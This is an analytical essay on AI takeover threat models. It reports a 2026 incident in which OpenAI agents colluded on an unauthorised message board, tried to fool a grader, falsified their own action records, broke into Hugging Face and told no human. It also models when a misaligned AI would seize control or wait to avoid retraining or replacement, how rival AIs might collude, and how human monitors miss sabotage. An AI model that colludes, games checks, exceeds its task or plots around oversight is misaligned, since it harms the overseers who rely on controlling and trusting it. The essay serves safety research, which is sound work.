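Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI models misbehave independently of one another. GPT-5.6 Sol did not share GPT-6 Astra's tendency to do worse on safety research, so two models from one developer can differ in how they misbehave. But agents from more than one company have set up unauthorised message boards. It seems safest to assume that five models from five developers give fewer than five independent chances of an aligned model. If they gave only two, the chance that none was aligned would be 81% instead of 59%.

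### Whether rivals could keep a bargain

If several misaligned AIs with different aims exist, each has a reason to work with the other AIs against people and a reason to betray those AIs. One critic of takeover scenarios illustrated this with a payoff table for two AIs, in which each number is an AI's percentage chance of ending up in control of everything.

| | B attacks first | B waits and grows |
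|---|---|---|
| **A attacks first** | A 20, B 20 | A 51, B 10 |
| **A waits and grows** | A 10, B 51 | A 50, B 50 |

If both wait, they grow strong enough to be sure of defeating humanity, and each then has an even chance of beating the other. But if A expects B to wait, it gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting, so it attacks. If A expects B to attack, it gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting, so it still attacks. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 20 instead of 50. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

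The numbers are made up, and the result depends on one percentage point. If a surprise attack gave A 49 instead of 51, A would do best to wait when its partner waits, and an alliance could hold. It would still be fragile, because waiting would be worthwhile for each AI only if it were about 91% sure that the other was waiting too.

Copies of one model would face a different choice. If each copy knows that the other will choose as it does, either both will attack or both will wait, and both prefer 50 to 20. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is rational. The copies may not even have a dilemma, since they might not mind which of them wins, like the twin in Arbel and colleagues' example who is happy to be punished for her sister's crimes.

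The critic gave several more reasons why alliances between rivals would not last:

- People who make deals usually have courts to enforce them. Only another powerful AI could enforce this one, and it would want to get rid of both parties.
- The AIs would grow at different speeds, and one that was falling behind would do best to strike early.
- Some aims clash over people. An AI that wanted to keep humans alive and drugged would have to stop an ally that planned to kill them.
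- An AI could win people's trust, and remove a competitor, by reporting its allies.

If one AI came close to winning, all the others would have a reason to help people stop it. But a coalition of AIs might hold together by sharing what it learned and destroying any AI that refused to join. The critic thought this was probably the worst case for humanity.

Most of this assumes that each AI would accept nothing less than everything. AIs with more modest aims could agree to share the gains, and people have kept many such agreements.

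An alliance between rivals should be easier to keep when it has few members. If each member independently has a 5% chance of betraying the rest, an alliance of two survives 90% of the time, one of five 77% and one of fifty 8%. Two AIs can also monitor each other more closely than fifty can. Having only a few advanced models with different aims could therefore be bad for people, because there would be less chance that any of them is aligned, and the others could make a deal more easily.

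Experiments have started to test whether very small groups of AI agents collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), language models played a bluffing game called Liar's Bar, and two of the players had a secret channel. Over 31 games the pair exchanged 1,869 messages, about 60 a game. They made pacts against the other players, often renewed them every round, and sometimes offered to sacrifice themselves for the alliance. So two agents can be enough for collusion, even when they are supposed to compete. But they had little at stake, and the experimenters had given them the channel.

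*Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents a secret channel in tasks where a larger group was supposed to cooperate, without suggesting that they should collude. In about 58% of the models tested, the pair did better for itself than when all the agents shared one public channel. This is weak evidence, because any improvement counted and chance alone would produce one in roughly half of the models. An AI judge also scored how collusive the agents' behaviour looked. That score rose by a point or more in only about 11% of the models, compared with 79% when the experimenters prompted the agents to collude.

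### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI agents acting together without permission happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw can't be used to break into 30–40% of the programs, which means many agents had an impossible task.

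The fullest independent account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They found that the agents downloaded software through a shared system, where some noticed traces of one another. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used the system to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents behind the later attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

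Within hours the agents could work out the correct flag for any task, and they would have received full marks for submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI did not use. Along the way they got past several technical barriers at OpenAI and at outside companies.

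About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the grading worked. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined in, though some may have helped only briefly. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

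### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that received its predecessor's findings became the main coordinator of the early work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. When the investigators sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over coordination and assigned agents to separate "lanes".

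The agents also invented rules as they went along, which let them put a hold on shared equipment, name an owner for a job, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

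The agents got some results that a lone agent could not, and the clearest example concerns the grading. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't see what happens next. On the board, an agent could arrange for a message about the grader to reach the others after its own run had ended. Sending one risked failing its task and could not benefit it. Coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left, and recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a large budget hesitated to end its run early for an experiment, but gave in when others told it to sacrifice itself.

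Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it were very long-lived. They add that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the study period.

The incident offers some evidence that copies think alike without communicating. At least two agents seem to have thought of personal mailboxes independently. At least three had found ways to falsify the record of their own actions before another agent published the version that spread. Agents also understood messages too terse for an outsider to follow, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But this similarity is easy to overestimate. The agent that started the board thought many others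 had discovered messaging at the same moment, but they had found its messages and copied the idea.

The copies made different choices. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private data set because it considered the email social engineering, and the agent that had asked for approval dropped the plan.

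No agent told a human. The investigators found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of alerting somebody, the chance that none did so would have been only 5%, so the true rate was probably lower. Even at 0.25%, a group of fifty would produce a report about 12% of the time and a group of five about 1%. The calculation is rough because these agents were influencing one another, but it suggests that 5% per system was a generous assumption for models like these. An easy way to report might have raised the rate.

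### How much the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they would cover and could remove confidential details from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model that did most of the work. The transcripts they received covered just over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

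The investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Their analysis may therefore have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said that the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm that it didn't.

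The main findings probably don't depend on these details. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that an internal research model was the main driver. It adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that the agents began cooperating in May, when a stuck agent asked whether another could upload a file that OpenAI's staff had forgotten to include.

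collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a similar case on the public internet, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on a small German volunteer wiki. The agents were working on web-search tasks, and they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts think this was probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, so the July incident was probably not an isolated event.

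### Five agents or fifty

Fifty agents are enough to start cooperating, since the board had only 53 members when it passed a thousand messages. But those 53 came from a pool of tens of thousands. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 6% of them ended up on the board. At that rate, about three of fifty agents would have joined, and probably none of five. Launching only a few agents offers little protection if the developer gives them a shared workspace, as many developers do, because those agents don't have to find one another first.

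A group of fifty would also have had fewer lucky finds. The attack on Hugging Face depended on a few discoveries, and the same agent found both the working credentials and the first way in. The group went from its first message on the board to running its own programs on Hugging Face's servers in under three days. If progress were proportional to numbers, fifty agents would have needed about nine weeks. They would probably have been quicker, since most of the 1,200 agents weren't there from the start and extra agents usually add less than their share. Nine weeks is still a long time for a developer to overlook fifty agents, and so small a group could spare few members for experiments that end their own runs.

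Five agents could hardly have divided the work this way, but they could still have shared what they learned and helped one another cheat, as the pairs in Liar's Bar did. They would also have been harder to notice. OpenAI began investigating in early July because heavy use by an earlier group of agents had crashed the shared system, and five agents would not have caused a crash.

These are all inferences, because nobody has rerun the incident with fewer agents. The incident also did not test whether agents would cooperate in a long-term bid for power. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they reasoned a great deal about fooling automatic checks but rarely about deceiving people. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the models had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they accepted orders from strangers so readily. The investigation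 did not cover this. If the explanation is right, fifty agents could cooperate too eagerly or hardly at all, depending on how their developer trained them.

The incident is weakest as evidence about rival AIs. Both models came from one developer, and their aims hardly conflicted, because a trick that fooled the grader would have helped every agent on the board. The two AIs in the payoff table have no similar shared gain.

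## Whether an AI would act early or wait

An AI that could not count on allies would have to decide for itself when to act. Suppose a misaligned model has a small chance of taking over today. If it behaves well for another year, it may gain more access, money and trust, which may raise its chance. But during that year its developer may notice what it is planning, change its aims by retraining it, or replace it with a successor that has different aims. Any of these would be about as bad for the AI as a failed takeover.

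An AI that acts early will probably fail and alert its developer that something is wrong, while one that waits may look harmless until it can win. Nobody has yet tested whether real systems weigh the choice this way, so the arguments on both sides rest on simple mathematical models whose assumptions are disputed.

### New rivals

In 2022, the critic who drew up the payoff table for two AIs also modelled the timing of an attack. The model assumes that every AI wants everything. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with pencils can't both succeed, so each new AI threatens the ones already running. The same applies to new versions of a product, since an update that changed an AI's goal from blue paperclips to red ones would put the two versions in conflict.

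Let P(t) be the chance that an AI could defeat humanity if it attacked after t years, and N(t) the number of AIs competing for control by then, including itself. If each of them has an equal chance of winning the war that follows,

overall chance = P(t) ÷ N(t)

N is the effective number of competitors, which can differ from the actual number because competitors are rarely equal. An early AI would face fewer effective rivals if it could use its head start to cripple newcomers, and more if newer, less buggy AIs could easily beat it.

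The AI does better by waiting as long as P grows proportionally faster than N. In the critic's examples, P starts at 1%. The table shows how the AI's overall chance changes when either P or N grows faster.

| Years waited | P doubles each year, N grows by half | P grows by half each year, N doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

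In the middle column, the AI becomes certain to defeat humanity after about 6.6 years, when there are roughly 15 AIs. Waiting longer would only add rivals, so it should attack then. It should also prefer a quick plan to a thorough one. A plan that has a 50% chance of working and is ready after three years, when there are only three or four AIs, would give it an overall chance of about 15%.

In the right-hand column, the AI's chance of success never rises above the 1% it starts with. Its best time to attack is therefore the first day, and the same would hold if it started with 10% or 0.001%. The critic drew the odd conclusion that the AIs worst at building up power have the most reason to attack at once, and expected many doomed attempts if most AIs were like this.

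An AI in that position might try to slow the growth in the number of rivals. It could sabotage AI companies, or arrange for another AI to cause a disaster that frightened people off building more. In the critic's example, the AI cuts the growth in rivals to 20% a year after three years, but doing so halves its own chance of beating humanity. Its best overall chance still doubles, to 2%. If the slowdown takes six years, too many rivals already exist by then, and the AI does better to attack on the first day.

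The critic remarked that building an early AI might take a huge facility and enormous resources. The number of competing AIs, N, would then hardly grow, and an AI would have little to fear from rivals. People would also find it easier to constrain the few AIs that existed. There would be few models, but each could have many copies. A million copies of one model add nothing to N if they all want the same outcome, so one developer could run an enormous population without giving any AI a reason to act early. AIs that could make a lasting agreement would also count as a single competitor.

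Competition from many other AIs might also discourage an AI from plotting. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a second-tier company's model that foresees an AI uprising in a few years. It could hide its aims and join in, but it expects so many AIs with different values to be competing by then that it might gain little or no power. The critic's AI would attack immediately here because it has no better option. But an AI that could get some of what it wanted from ordinary work might give up on takeover.

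### Losing its aims before it can act

An AI with no rivals could still lose its chance to act by waiting. Ben Millwood, in *Can the AI afford to wait?*, considers a model that knows it is still in training and earns high scores to hide an aim that would mean nothing to people. Further training might change that aim by accident. Its developers might try a new alignment technique on it, or abandon it because a competitor's model is better or because the board has fired the chief executive. Replacing one random aim with another would be a catastrophe for the AI, though people wouldn't much care.

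Some researchers expect training not to change a schemer's hidden aim. Once the model does whatever earns a high score, the aim no longer affects the score, so training does not push the aim in any direction. Millwood replies that nothing then prevents the aim from changing either.

Carlsmith doubts that training would improve a model's skills without changing its aims. Suppose a trillionaire offers an altruist billions to give away in return for a million years of stacking bricks in the desert. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. The altruist's values would probably change along with the technique, and by the end the altruist might care a great deal about bricks and very little about charity.

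In principle, a model could protect its aim by arranging its own workings so that it performs badly whenever the aim changes, and training would then tend to preserve the aim. This is a form of gradient hacking, and Carlsmith thinks it would be hard for any AI that was not wildly superhuman. Millwood thinks the key question is whether an AI learns this kind of gradient hacking before it can attempt a takeover. If it doesn't, the first attempt may come from a hurried and rather weak AI that is still worse than people at many mental tasks.

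Millwood suggested that such an AI would weigh the rate at which its aims decay against the rate at which its chances improve. A short calculation makes this exact. Let h be the rate, per year, at which the AI loses its opportunity through retraining, replacement or discovery. If h is 2, this happens every six months on average. The probability that the AI still has its opportunity after t years is e^(−ht), so an AI that plans to act after t years succeeds with probability

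S(t) = P(t) × e^(−ht)

The slope of S is e^(−ht) × (P′ − hP), where P′ is the slope of P. This is positive when P′ ÷ P, the proportional growth rate of P, is greater than h. The AI should therefore wait while that rate is above h, and act as soon as it isn't.

If P doubles every year, its proportional growth rate is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. With replacement every six months on average (h = 2), waiting a year doubles P but leaves the AI a 14% chance of still being in place. If P starts at 1%, the AI's overall chance of success would drop to 0.27%, so it does better to act now. With replacement every three years on average (h = 0.33), the same wait raises its overall chance to about 1.4%. If it waited 6.6 years, until P reached 100%, its overall chance would be about 11%. The other 89% of the time it would be replaced first, perhaps without anyone having known what it was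 planning.

A developer could realistically replace its model twice a year, since Anthropic released three versions of Claude Opus within nine months. However, a developer may keep an old model running after its successor appears.

An AI that faces both replacement and rivals should wait only while P grows faster than h plus the growth rate of N. If N grows by half each year, its growth rate is about 0.41. Adding an h of 0.33 gives 0.74, which is more than P's growth rate of 0.69. The AI would therefore do better to act now, though it would do better to wait if it faced only rivals, or only replacement every three years.

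### Successors with similar aims

The calculation assumes that the AI loses everything when it is replaced, but a successor might have similar goals. Suppose the successor takes over the AI's position, and the AI values the successor's victory at a fraction s of its own. Each replacement then reduces the value the AI expects by a fraction 1 − s, so the rate to compare with P's growth becomes h × (1 − s). With replacement every six months and P doubling yearly, the AI would wait if s were above about 65%.

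Carlsmith described a similar case when GPT-6 was still a future model. Suppose that OpenAI's controls are good enough to stop GPT-6 from escaping, that GPT-7 follows a year later, and that GPT-8, a year after that, will be able to escape. GPT-6 has a hidden aim, which it can preserve through its own training by behaving well. But GPT-6 will never be able to escape, so preserving the aim helps only if GPT-8 promotes it. GPT-6 might manage to influence GPT-7's training, and GPT-7 might do the same for GPT-8, though both would be monitored. The three models might have similar aims anyway because OpenAI built them in similar ways. Or GPT-6 might leave a hidden weakness in some code, hoping that GPT-8 would use it to escape and then promote GPT-6's aim in return.

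Carlsmith thinks that GPT-6's values would at least be closer to GPT-8's than to any given person's, though different training might make them diverge a lot. If so, an early AI may have reason to hide and to help its successors even when it has no prospects of its own. That reason may be stronger when there are few developers, because one company that keeps using the same method will probably produce more similar models than ten companies using different methods.

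In written scenarios, the models that Hao and Ho trained to identify with their weights accepted shutdown much more readily if an identical deployment would take over. This suggests that s might depend partly on how training shapes a model's view of itself, so a developer could unintentionally make a model more or less willing to wait.

### What slow development changes

Slow development would probably lower both h and the growth rate of P. Its net effect on timing depends on what makes P grow.

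A finished model's weights don't change, so its chance of taking over can rise only if its circumstances improve. People may run more copies of it, give it more permissions, connect it to more machinery or come to depend on it. Copies may also store what they learn in notes that later copies can read. Continued training could make the model more capable, but that is the process most likely to change its aims. If people improved their defences while the model stayed the same, its chance of taking over could fall, and the AI would then gain nothing by waiting even if nobody ever replaced it.

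The table shows how different kinds of slowing could affect the choice. The rates are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the AI will act at some point.

| What slows down | Growth rate of P (per year) | Replacement rate h (per year) | Better time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 2 | Now |
| Everything, to a third of its speed | 0.23 | 0.67 | Now |
| Only the arrival of new models | 0.69 | 0.33 | Later |
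| The arrival of new models, and growth in copies and access | 0.1 | 0.33 | Now |

If everything slows by the same factor, the AI's best choice stays the same. It has the most reason to wait if companies stop training new models but keep installing the old ones everywhere, because its influence then grows every year and successors pose little threat to it.

If a developer runs only fifty copies, with limited permissions and no prospect of more, the AI's chance of success (P) hardly grows, so it gains very little by waiting. A small population is also easier to monitor, which may raise the yearly chance of catching the AI (h). An h of 50% would cancel the benefit of P doubling every year.

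Slow progress would also give an AI with short-term goals less reason to scheme. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that cares only about how many gold coins it can collect in the next six months. If it can't escape for at least a year, it has no reason to scheme to escape. Arguments about scheming often assume that an AI would care equally about all times, including millions of years from now, but Carlsmith sees only weak grounds for expecting this. Fast progress may bring an opportunity soon enough for even an impatient AI to act on, but only AIs with very long-term aims would wait a decade for one.

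### Whether to act at all

The rule for replacement gives only the best time for an attempt. An AI can also choose never to make one, and it will act only if an attempt is better than continuing to comply.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares these choices directly. Time passes in steps, and the AI earns one unit of reward in each step that it keeps running. It values a unit that arrives one step later at a fraction γ (gamma) of a unit now. While people remain in control, they shut it down with probability p in each step. If the AI always complies, its expected reward is

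1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it seizes control, it pays a one-off cost C and earns nothing in that step. After that it earns a unit in every step with no risk of shutdown, which is worth

γ ÷ (1 − γ) − C

In Saklakov's main example, γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step. Complying is worth about 50 units, and seizing control is worth 99 before subtracting any losses from doing so. The AI should seize control unless it would lose more than about 49 units in the process. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, would give up less than 4 units to seize control. With γ at 0.5 and a 50% risk of shutdown, an AI would not seize control even if it lost nothing by doing so, because it hardly cares what happens later.

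Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that conditions never change. Under these assumptions, the AI gains nothing by delaying, so its only sensible plans are to act immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's odds, which is the case that matters most for timing.

Suppose that a takeover is no longer certain to succeed but has probability q of success, that the AI gets nothing if it fails because people shut it down, and that the attempt has no other downside. Acting then has an expected value of 99q, which is more than the 50.25 from complying only if the chance of success is above about 51%. This extension is not in Saklakov's paper, and it greatly weakens the conclusion that a patient AI would nearly always fight.

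The required chance depends heavily on how long the AI expects to last. If each step is a month and γ stays at 0.99, the figures are:

| Average time before shutdown | Value of complying (units) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.7 | 6% |
| 3 years | 26.7 | 27% |
| About 8 years (1% a month) | 50.25 | 51% |
| Never | 100 | No chance is high enough |

An AI with a 1% chance of success would comply in every row, even if it had only six months left, the case in which acting now was better than acting later. Its best plan is to keep working until someone shuts it down. The stream of doomed attacks the critic describes therefore requires AIs that gain nothing from complying.

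Slow replacement also raises the chance of success an AI would need before acting, since it has more to lose. But if its odds keep improving, a longer life gives it more time to reach that chance. An AI that expected to last three years, and whose chance of success doubled yearly from 1%, would pass 27% in just under five years if it lasted that long.

The AI in the model also earns the same in each step whether or not it is in control, so it gains only safety from shutdown by taking over. A takeover would help many aims much more than that. If the AI earned ten times as much after taking over, the 51% in the table would fall to about 5%. Carlsmith's extreme example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might make a dozen before its developers caught and retrained it, or 10⁷⁰ after a successful takeover, so even a very small chance of success might be enough for it to try.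 An AI that wanted at least one paperclip could be almost completely satisfied straight away, so a takeover would add very little.

Much therefore depends on how ambitious AIs are. Carlsmith points out that many people would find a billion dollars useful, and many would achieve more of their political goals as president, but few start companies or run for office in the hope of getting there. Trying takes a lot of effort and usually fails. AIs that have not yet escaped human control would be in a similar position. Carlsmith's later *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily. Without that assumption, an AI's choice becomes much more complicated. Even with these doubts, *Scheming AIs* gave a probability of about 25% that standard training would make a capable, goal-directed model behave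 well largely to gain power later.

People would also react to what they thought an AI might do. Saklakov treats this as a game in which people can either trust the AI or shut it down first. If both sides know that the AI would gain by fighting, people do best to strike first, and an AI that expects this has no reason to hold back. Uncertainty about whether the AI would succeed doesn't remove this problem. In the extended model, if alarmed officials raised the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10% a month, the minimum chance of success at which the AI would attack would fall from 51% to about 9%, so their precaution would make an attack more attractive.

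Such a spiral might start more easily with few systems, because officials would lose little by switching them off, which would make the threat of a shutdown credible. Fifty copies would have more reason to fear being switched off than a large AI workforce would, but much less ability to prevent it.

### Other options and bad judgement

An AI has options besides attempting a takeover and staying silent. One reader told Millwood that people rarely consider taking over the world, and that an AI weaker than everyone else combined would probably try other things first. It could trade with people, argue for legal rights and then use them, or publish arguments for its values, which might go on persuading people after its developer had deleted it. These options would be more honest than scheming, because the AI would have to admit that its values differed from ours. Millwood thought the reply was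 sensible and accepted that takeover looks much less attractive to an AI that isn't confident of winning.

These options are probably most useful to an AI when there are few others like it. If millions of copies asked for computing time, granting it would be expensive, and officials might reasonably see the copies as a threat. The head of the company could consider an unusual request from one of only fifty copies.

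Another reader thought Millwood had made the weakest dangerous AI too rational. This reader expected such systems to vary, with some probably trying to break out when they should wait and others waiting when they should act. A third reader expected any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to reason quite well, though weaker systems might make reckless attempts earlier. The second reader replied that an AI could understand the world well and still be bad at thinking about its own values and future versions, because training might never have rewarded that skill.

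Another commenter expected early attacks mainly because AIs would overestimate themselves. The commenter also doubted that AIs would have fixed goals, and an AI without fixed goals would not rebel just to stop training from changing it.

If copies misjudged their chances independently, fifty copies would make far fewer premature attempts than a million would, as with other open misbehaviour. But copies of one model may share the same misjudgement, so a model that overestimated its chances might make its attempt with all fifty copies in the same week.

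### Deals with early misaligned AIs

A developer could also make the first offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes CoCo-Q, a fictional model that automates software engineering at an AI company in March 2028. CoCo-Q is misaligned, but it knows that it can't take over the company. It mostly does its job but sabotages safety research where nobody can check, and the sabotage goes unnoticed. In December the company releases a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to a takeover. If the company had made a deal with CoCo-Q, it might have learned of the danger in time.

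The proposal is for AIs that are too weak to win, which Redwood Research defines as having no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, directly or through a successor. The developer would promise such an AI money to spend on its own aims, if those aims were harmless. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research, point out security weaknesses, and disclose any signals that copies used to collude.

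AIs can't sign contracts, so the developer would pay the money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of it would probably stay invested until people had better tools for reading a model's motives. They could then examine the stored weights and records to see whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain.

An early schemer might accept a deal with people because its other options are poor. It could hope that its successors would share its aims, but this would be little comfort if it cared mainly about itself. It could try to give a successor its own aims, but it would have to do this in secret, and the developer had just failed to give the AI the aims it intended despite having far more freedom. It could also help a successor and hope for a reward, which Redwood Research compares to betraying a besieged city and hoping that the conquering army will pay. But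 the two could not agree on terms before the successor existed, whereas people can already negotiate.

The hard part would be getting the AI to believe the promise. A copy that revealed its misalignment would give the developer valuable information and then, by default, forget the conversation. The AI would also know that researchers sometimes try to train false beliefs into models. Redwood Research suggests setting up the foundation early, paying promptly whenever an AI can immediately show that it has kept a bargain, and adopting a rule that developers never lie in specially marked messages.

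How much people would have to offer an AI not to attempt a takeover would depend on its chance of success and its attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, consider an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, and it might not believe them. They propose training AIs to care less and less about each extra dollar. In their example, an AI's utility from wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). Its utility is 0.98 at about $394 and can never exceed 1, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to it than a few hundred dollars. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, it prefers an offer of about $394 to a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Spread over time, this is roughly 10 cents a day.

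Thornley and MacAskill say that such an AI would still rebel if it thought success was more likely than payment. The method therefore suits AIs whose success is doubtful, including very capable ones still in training. It also depends on lessons from small gambles carrying over to the largest possible one. In early experiments, the lessons carried over substantially but imperfectly.

If each copy cared only about its own pay, fifty copies would cost less than $20,000 in total, while a million would cost nearly $400 million. If the copies cared equally about one another, a single payment would be enough for either group.

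In the online discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, a critic worried that cautious AIs might do nothing, perhaps being too cautious even to accept a deal, or might take deals until more capable AIs took over. The critic also thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a misaligned AI's confession in a laboratory. The authors replied that people would see a failed takeover only if the AI had thought the attempt worthwhile, which would probably mean a chance of success above 1%, and that this is a lot of risk to accept for a warning. They added that anyone with access to a risk-averse schemer could test it by giving it money to donate and seeing whether it spent the money on something else.

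The critic raised another problem that seems harder to answer. A developer whose model admitted to scheming might simply retrain it until it no longer accepted deals. This could replace models that are willing to talk with more dangerous ones that aren't. A developer with only one advanced model would be especially tempted to retrain it, since withdrawing it would leave the company with no advanced model to use.

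Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* calls deals a third line of defence, for cases where training has failed to give a model the right aims and monitoring has failed to catch the problem. It adds that researchers disagree about how coherent models' goals are, and that a model without stable goals might not honour an agreement. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes giving an AI the things it wants that take few resources to provide, so that it can concentrate on helping with safety work.

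Slow development would give a developer more time to build a record of kept promises, but the developer might also have to offer an AI more to cooperate. An AI that started with a 1% chance of taking over, doubled it every year and expected to be replaced within six months could not improve on that 1% by waiting. If its developer kept each model for three years on average, waiting could raise the same AI's chance to about 11%, even after counting the risk of being replaced first. If the AI valued resources in proportion to their amount and fully trusted the developer, a fair offer would have to rise from about 1% of everything to about 11%.

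## Defences that gain and lose from small numbers

A developer that would rather not bargain with its AIs can use older defences. People can monitor the AIs, restrict their access, approve their important decisions, switch them off, and study them before building anything more capable. All of these should be easier when there are few copies. But other defences need many AIs, or several different ones, and these are partly lost when only a few systems exist.

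### People watching AIs

Suppose a developer employs 1,000 people to review what its AIs do. If it runs 200 copies, five reviewers can watch each one. If it runs 200,000, each reviewer has 200 copies to watch. The simplest argument for keeping the number of copies small is that no realistic amount of hiring would close this gap.

Even the good ratio is less favourable than it looks, because AIs write much faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers who run several AI agents at once, cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents and about 5.3 for an adult reading. A copy producing 40 tokens a second around the clock writes about 3.5 million tokens a day, while a reviewer reading for eight hours straight would get through about 150,000. It would take about 23 reviewers to read everything that one copy wrote.

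The table shows how much 1,000 such reviewers could read. The slower speed is typical of today's agents, and the faster one is Dean's estimate for copies that run on specialised chips.

| Copies running | Reviewers per copy | Share they could read at 40 tokens a second | Share at 1,350 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 88% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 5 | 22% | 0.65% |
| 200,000 | 0.005 | 0.02% | 0.0007% |

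A sensible developer would point reviewers at the riskiest actions rather than have them read everything, but fast copies also leave less time to step in. A copy that thinks 30 times faster than a person gets through 15 hours of work during a reviewer's half-hour break. A developer that limits itself to a few copies and has chips to spare will be tempted to run those copies fast, which would remove much of the advantage of having few.

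Reading an AI's work does not ensure that people catch its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which cause no visible error. The participants ran tests and looked at the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage inserted by the coding agent they were working with. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

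If each reviewer has a 6% chance of noticing a given piece of sabotage, at least one of five independent reviewers would notice it 27% of the time, and at least one of twenty would notice it 71% of the time. Real reviewers would do worse if they all looked in the same places, and better if they were specialists who expected sabotage. Assigning more reviewers to each copy helps, but five could easily miss the sabotage.

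### How many agents one person can supervise

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 programmers who were already managing several agents each. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once. The most each had run ranged from three to eight, except for one programmer who could hand small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions. The researchers then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention and tested it on 16 developers. With it, the developers finished 63% more work and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. Better tools therefore seem to raise the number of agents a person can keep busy faster than the number they can properly check.

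A survey of 1,488 American workers by Boston Consulting Group points to a similar number. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people using up to three AI tools felt more productive, but reported productivity fell among those using four or more. Work that needed close oversight of AI came with 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload. The survey counted tools rather than copies, and people judged their own productivity, so it is weak evidence for any particular limit.

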